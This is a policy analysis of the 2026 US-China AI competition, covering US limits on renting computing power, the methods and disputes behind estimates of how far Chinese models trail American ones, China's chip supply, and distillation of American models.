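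A group of 758 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³ operations) in under two weeks if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. The same group would take more than ten years to train a model needing 10²⁶ operations, a scale that the largest American training runs had probably passed by 2025. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence for research and modest models, but far too little for a frontier model.

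The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building, their total is about 14 million TPP and the data centre needs a licence. Separate sites count as one if they share their work. The rule also covers an intermediary that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese client, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

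Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its clients, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation. The rule also applies to chips already abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips legally in 2024 now needs permission to rent more than a certain number of them to Chinese companies.

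The rule has two large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent capacity there. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports them. The exemption would help a company such as ByteDance keep running a video app abroad, but not train a chatbot.

The rule also addresses two other routes to computing power. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports. BIS also tightened the rules for foundries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), these rules immediately affect some designers in Israel as well as Chinese ones.

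The rule is an "interim final rule", so it applies at once while BIS collects public comments until 19 January 2027. Congress has not passed a law on renting computing power, and lawyers doubt that BIS can restrict it without one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover selling computing as a service, since the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over such services. It now regulates the chips instead. When a foreign data centre starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, which existing law covers.

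BIS says that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. On this reading, a site with 200 H100s needs a licence if one Chinese client rents most of them, even though the site's total is far below 12 million TPP.

The claim is hard to believe. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, treating such training as a warning sign of possible military or intelligence use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). If most large rentals had already needed a licence, BIS would presumably have said so then.

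The timing was partly due to a scandal about Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. In early November, leaks alleged an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive, whom some American media called a suspected Chinese spy. The news agency AFP noted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that it could not verify the spying claim. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* mentions press reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS.

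Whether or not they were true, these stories made it harder for officials to leave the rental market unregulated. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. The rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

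Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so the administration could refuse nearly all of them or approve most. Rhodium Group expects the administration to end up somewhere between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

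## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were usually about as good as American models released four to nine months earlier. Published estimates of the gap range from little more than one month to nearly a year, and the lowest and highest are for the same model. The estimates are based on different tests and different definitions of the gap.

### From test scores to months

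A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. A simple average of benchmark scores is a poor measure of overall ability, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. The US government and Epoch AI instead use item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time.

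In the simplest version, the chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are *e*^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. Researchers look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures.

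The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Researchers usually convert scores into months by asking how long ago the leading country's best model was only as good as the follower's best model is now. This is the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can only be forecast until the follower gets there.

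Even the backward-looking gap depends on which American model one counts from, because new models come out months apart. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. That puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5.

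A backward-looking gap also grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. Measurements taken just after a big Chinese release therefore show the gap near its smallest, and many of the best-known estimates were made in the weeks after such releases.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's main estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and concluded that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The agency used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to draw trend lines for the two countries. It tested V4 itself on nine benchmarks in five fields:

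| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
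| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Estimated ability, in points | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

Every additional 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). Each score has a 28-point margin of error, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

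A ratio of 12.5 makes a large difference on moderately difficult tasks and little on easy ones. If V4 has a 50% chance of success on a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and if V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have 58%. But if V4 already has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 99%, a gain of only nine percentage points.

Although the odds ratio is 12.5, GPT-5.5 solved a little over twice as many of the hacking challenges as V4. Average scores differ by less than the odds because most tests include tasks that both models usually solve or both rarely solve. If a test had equal numbers of tasks that V4 solves 90%, 50% and 1% of the time, V4 would average 47%, and a model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would average 68%.

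On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, however, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But according to AI Central's *A week of new models*, the report also said that V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and was three to six months behind the frontier.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of those three. Two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the questions.

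Other evidence also suggests that Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally tailoring their models to public tests. American laboratories also tailor their models to tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning to benchmarks standard practice at a remarkable number of companies, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind.

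### Objections to the eight months

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and the department's leaders have not been neutral about the results. When CAISI published an earlier comparison in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI could therefore choose tests that make the Chinese model look bad.

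CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. This is a good answer to the charge that it dropped tests on which V4 did well, but a weaker one to the charge that it favoured fields in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. NIST had reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks.

The weighting adds to this worry, because CAISI weighted its five fields equally and V4 took only one test each in cyber and abstract reasoning. The three tests on which V4 did badly therefore carried about half the weight in its score. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking result from a sample of the tasks.

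Outsiders can't check PortBench either, because CAISI has not released it or described it in detail. This secrecy is hard to avoid, since publishing the questions would let developers train on them.

Another problem is that CAISI limited how much text a model could process in its attempts at the software and hacking tasks. It applied the same kind of limit to every model to keep the comparison fair, but Chinese models tend to need more text to reach an answer. According to Hindustan Times, a study by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and coauthors found that a DeepSeek model used 23 times more tokens than an OpenAI model for about the same result. A fixed limit could make such a model fail some tasks that it would eventually have solved.

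Some of what CAISI did suggests that it acted in good faith. It reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score DeepSeek had reported, to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Ihle's estimate for private tests is also close to CAISI's. Eight months seems a fair estimate for hard, unfamiliar tasks but is probably too long for the kinds of work that public tests cover.

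### Epoch's seven months

The most quoted estimate is Epoch AI's, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date when the best American model's score was no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

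The gap was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat the score of GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The data series ends in December 2025, so the seven-month figure covers about three years and doesn't measure the gap in 2026.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed.

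The same page also gives an average gap of eight ECI points, which is hard to reconcile with four months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take about seven months. Part of the discrepancy may come from a rule that treats nearly equal scores as ties, which shortens the gap in months but not in points. Either way, the four-month figure is weak evidence that China has halved the gap.

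Comparisons over long periods are also less reliable because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks for every model in history. Once most good models score above 90% on a test, for example, the test reveals little about which is better. Item response theory helps by estimating how hard each test is, but it can't recover differences that the tests never measured.

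### Estimates for cyber skills alone

Several of the most careful estimates cover only the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Governments care about this ability in particular because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The gap is roughly how long defenders have between a closed model's release and the arrival of similar abilities in open-weight models, which nobody controls.

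Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in 2026. It tested GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short, narrow tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months, so by its tests the open models had been catching up. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in this field when it came out, but considered it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

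Lyptus Research reached a similar figure by timing human experts on 291 hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

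On cyber skills, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch report as putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in "intelligence". This is misleading, because the article almost certainly meant the same finding, which doesn't cover mathematics, writing or ordinary programming.

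### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and started a new argument about whether China had caught up. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks with software tools. None of the 35 tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

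The same article measures K3's gap in several ways, and the results show how much the method matters:

| Method | K3's gap, in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, to Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by a weighted average of tests. Short coding problems and tool use make up 58% of its index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on both. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability.

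The ECI figures are also uncertain, because Epoch had not yet scored K3. The analyst calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the results then available, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That score placed K3 between an American model from 5 February and one from 5 March, which gives the gaps of 5.3 and 4.4 months. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% range runs from about the level of GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, to that of GPT-5.5, released in late April 2026, so K3's gap could be anywhere from three to seven months.

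The British and American institutes tested K3's cyber skills together. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model looks much further from the frontier than it does in Moonshot's results:

- **Attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine.** The testers gave models 41 known weaknesses to exploit. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on 20 of the 41, on average.
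- **Attacking a simulated company network.** K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven.

The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities. With those safeguards on, the American models would give the public less help. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

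### Percentages without a fixed meaning

Stanford University's AI Index of 2026 put America's lead at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model had 1,503 points, 2.7% more than the best Chinese model's 1,464.

Only the difference between two Arena scores means anything. A lead of 39 points implies that the higher model wins a comparison with probability

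1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, voters would still prefer it 56% of the time, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every score, the lead would rise to 8.4%. A win rate of 56% is a small advantage, but it describes which answers people like, and most people who vote aren't setting the models problems that take an expert all day.

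In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed by a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. LiveBench scores have a real zero, unlike Arena's, so comparing them by percentage is meaningful. But near the top of a test, the points lost are more informative, and DeepSeek's model lost 14% more than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). The 3% also doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

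### The autumn of 2026

In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Four months earlier, K3 had ranked third on that index.

The gap was 3% on one test and 18 points on a different test eight weeks later, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. American companies had also released much better models, so some of the widening was probably real.

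The article's headline figure, that Chinese models may fall behind by "up to nine months", is a projection. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and assumes that the new limits on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) will slow the Chinese companies down. The rental rule took effect only eight days before the article appeared, so it had little time to affect any model's scores.

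### American models that the public can't use

Nearly all these estimates use public release dates, and American companies don't release everything they build. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to about forty partners, as AI Central reported. Anthropic's employees had been able to use a version since 24 February.

scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, 5.5 points above K3. Counting it makes no difference to K3's backward-looking gap, which depends on when American models passed K3's level and not on how far they have gone since. It makes a large difference to the forward-looking gap. On the analyst's trend line, Chinese models reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic's announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months.

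Delays before release also affect the gap. If American companies typically held a finished model for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Chinese companies released theirs at once, the real gap would be six weeks longer than the published one. Chinese companies presumably do some testing too, so only the difference between the delays should be added. The analyst thinks more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month.

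In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi sees a case for putting GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind American models, but only by public release date and "ignoring the Mythos class of models". He also regards benchmark scores as an upper limit on how good an open model is in practice.

In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty, and predicted that talk of China catching up would stop once those models were released. The November standings fit that prediction fairly well, although the change in the index's method makes it hard to tell exactly how well.

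### A Chinese lead and an unbridgeable American one

China leads on none of the broad measures. Every model that set a record on Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and American models also came first on the general rankings of 2026. Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would lead by September 2023, but no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until eight months after that. Nicolas Chaillan said in 2021 that the race was a "done deal" in China's favor, but Chinese models were still months behind five years later.

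Chinese models have beaten American ones on some tests. K3 came first on a ranking for designing web pages. GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on a new exam of office work, which Z.ai could not have trained for, according to Hindustan Times. In CAISI's tests of late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics competition, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. On mathematics alone, China appeared to have caught up, but GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark and Kimi K2 Thinking only 40%.

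The opposite claim, that America's lead is too large to close, does no better. Epoch's scores show how long Chinese developers took to pass some of the main American models:

| American model | Released | Chinese model with a higher score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

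The scores in the last two rows are close enough that the true order could be different, so these delays could easily be off by a few months. Still, Chinese companies reached each of these levels within little more than a year. American companies stayed ahead because they had released better models by then.

A seven-month lead can matter a great deal when models improve quickly. Researchers often measure progress by how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a human, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every four months, as scaling01 reports, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. If it doubled only once a year, the same lead would mean tasks about 1.5 times as long. The gap could therefore stay at seven months while the practical difference between the two countries' models grew.

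Whether Chinese models are projected to overtake American ones depends on the index used. In July 2026, the analyst's extended trend lines showed Chinese models moving ahead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

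## What Chinese laboratories had to work with, and whether the controls slowed them

Chinese laboratories stayed within months of American ones despite having far less computing power, partly because they relied heavily on American technology and research. They bought, rented or smuggled American chips, but they also used methods that American researchers had published and trained some models on the answers of American ones, and the chip controls affect neither of these practices.

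### Where the chips came from

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million in the autumn of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chinese companies rented about a million of these from foreign data centres. The institute attributed nearly a quarter of the total to rented computing power and a fifth to smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reports. That leaves a little over half for chips that China bought legally or made itself.

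Some of the legal purchases date from before the controls. DeepSeek reportedly bought 20,000 Nvidia A100s then, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Sales continued afterwards because Nvidia designed weaker chips for China. In 2025, 2.2 million Nvidia AI chips reached the country, 55% of the Chinese market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Official sales nearly stopped in 2026, when Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and favours slowing AI down if safety requires it, reports that Chinese firms then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards. These cards, normally used for games and design, fall just under the American limits.

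Most of the renting takes place in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* finds that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the computing power Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants.

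The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations have documented, and the higher figures allow for undetected smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. Part of the evidence is a mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade statistics, but those statistics also include ordinary servers.

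Estimates of the total differ widely:

| Estimate | Date | Total, millions of H100-equivalents | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 (implied) | Not given | A third |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 | More than a third | Not given |
| Institute for Progress | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 | Nearly a quarter | A fifth |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About 6 (implied) | A fifth | Not given |

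ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the April estimate a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much work Chinese chips were doing. But it was written with knowledge of the first result and calls its method less precise, so the agreement only weakly supports the April estimate. Between April and November, ChinaTalk's implied total doubled and its rented share fell by almost half. China added chips in those months, but ChinaTalk had also built a new estimation model, so the change doesn't measure growth.

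Rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

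### The claim that America has sixteen times as much

80,000 Hours writes that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The figure comes from the Institute for Progress and, according to ServerNews, refers to computing power for training AI, which is only part of a country's total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage in total capacity at roughly ten times, and Rhodium Group expects it to peak at seven times in 2027 if Washington takes a lenient approach.

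How much other factors have to explain depends on the ratio of computing power used. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind, but the actual lag is about 6.5 months. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, a sixteenfold gap is four doublings of about 3.25 months each, and a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings. China is therefore doing as well as if it had four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the benefit of distillation.

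At the same rate, a ratio of ten gives an expected lag of about 11 months and reduces the unexplained part from 6.5 months to 4.3. A ratio of seven gives a lag of about nine months and reduces the unexplained part to 2.6. The rate was meant for training compute, so applying it to national totals is rough, but the comparison shows how sensitive the estimate is to the ratio.

The lag in months grows slowly as the ratio of computing power rises, because each step forward takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. A laboratory also needs only enough chips for its own training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000, a small fraction of what China had by 2026. A national shortage limits how many experiments laboratories can run and how many users they can serve before it prevents a single large training run. CSIS cites expert estimates that one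 frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, at which point the national total would matter much more.

### Why Huawei can't make up the difference

American companies produce about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours. The gap in what the two countries use is smaller because American chips are expected to supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. China's own production depends on Huawei's designs, SMIC's factories and CXMT's memory, all of which have problems.

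Huawei's Ascend chips are well behind Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Specifications published by Tom's Hardware fit this. Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Rubin does 35 quadrillion in training, or 17.5 times as many. Rubin has twice the memory and about five times the memory speed, but its links to other chips are only 1.3 times as fast. Huawei has long experience in networking and tries to make up for weak chips by connecting very large numbers of them.

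That strategy needs a lot of chips, and SMIC can't make enough. It is stuck at 7 nanometres because it can't buy better machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes very generously that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei actually planned for around 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Many of those chips went into a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest but has only about 7% of the computing power of America's largest. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that much of Huawei's output in early 2026 still used stockpiled dies that TSMC had made before the rules tightened.

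ServerNews reports that Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to higher Chinese output. CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Raising that share to 60% would triple the same factory's supply, so this bottleneck could ease faster than SMIC's. In 2026 Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

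### Methods and people

Chinese researchers have become very good at saving computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described two main ways of doing this in testimony to a House committee.

One way to train a model with less computation is to have it use only some of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter, training a model that uses all of its trillion parameters takes 6 trillion operations per token. If it uses only 50 billion of them, training takes 300 billion, a twentieth as many.

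The other is to reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs of tokens to relate. If the model picks out 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one, that falls to about 200 million, though picking them also takes some computation. DeepSeek developed a method called sparse attention that does this, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot designed a different method for texts of up to a million tokens.

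China also has skilled researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. Money is scarcer. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some of the compute shortage at small Chinese laboratories would therefore exist even without export controls.

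Being behind also has advantages. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They can read about promising techniques, skip ideas that have already failed, and buy cheaper versions of training data that American laboratories paid to develop. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States in these ways. 80,000 Hours gives about the same lag, but ChinaTalk credits the difference to following in general, of which distillation is one part. ChinaTalk's reading seems better, since neither figure comes from an experiment comparing a laboratory's training with and without distilled data.

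### What is known about distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese competitors distill American companies' models without permission.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported such attempts, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the most detailed report, Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It later accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

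If each interaction produced 2,000 tokens, the 16 million interactions would yield 32 billion tokens and the 151 million about 300 billion. Large models now train on more than ten trillion tokens, so even the larger total would be at most a few percent of the training data. But distilled answers are useful mainly in post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks using much less data. Chan makes a similar distinction in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He expects measures against distillation to slow intermediate updates soon, and limits on renting computing power to affect the big pre-training runs behind flagship models.

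Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes in the model's architecture. Several other Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese officials have defended the technique as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, a group of American technology companies also wrote a letter rejecting the charge that Kimi is based on stolen material. OpenAI, which had itself complained of distillation, signed the letter days later.

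The best evidence from outside the companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It shows that Chinese universities and companies use American models to produce training data, that firms sell software to automate the work, and that Beijing encourages distillation. But the documents mostly describe smaller models for industry, and they don't show how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's best models.

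The accusations against those laboratories rest on account records that outsiders can't inspect. The American companies have an interest in the matter, but they can also see who uses their services, and large-scale distillation probably took place. Its effect is much less certain. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, reasonably wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* is also sceptical of how Anthropic presented its case.

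### Did the controls slow China?

Supporters say the controls started late and had loopholes. Heim argued in January 2025 that badly chosen thresholds had lost the United States a year, because Nvidia could sell China the nearly equivalent H800 until October 2023. He also thought that controls would affect the long-term supply of chips but would not stop the current generation of models, which needed only about 20,000 chips. Anthropic goes further and calls the controls "incredibly successful", saying that Chinese laboratories stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. This claim is hard to disprove because any Chinese success can be attributed to a loophole.

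Chinese companies' own statements are better evidence. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts in late 2026 that its model training would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity.

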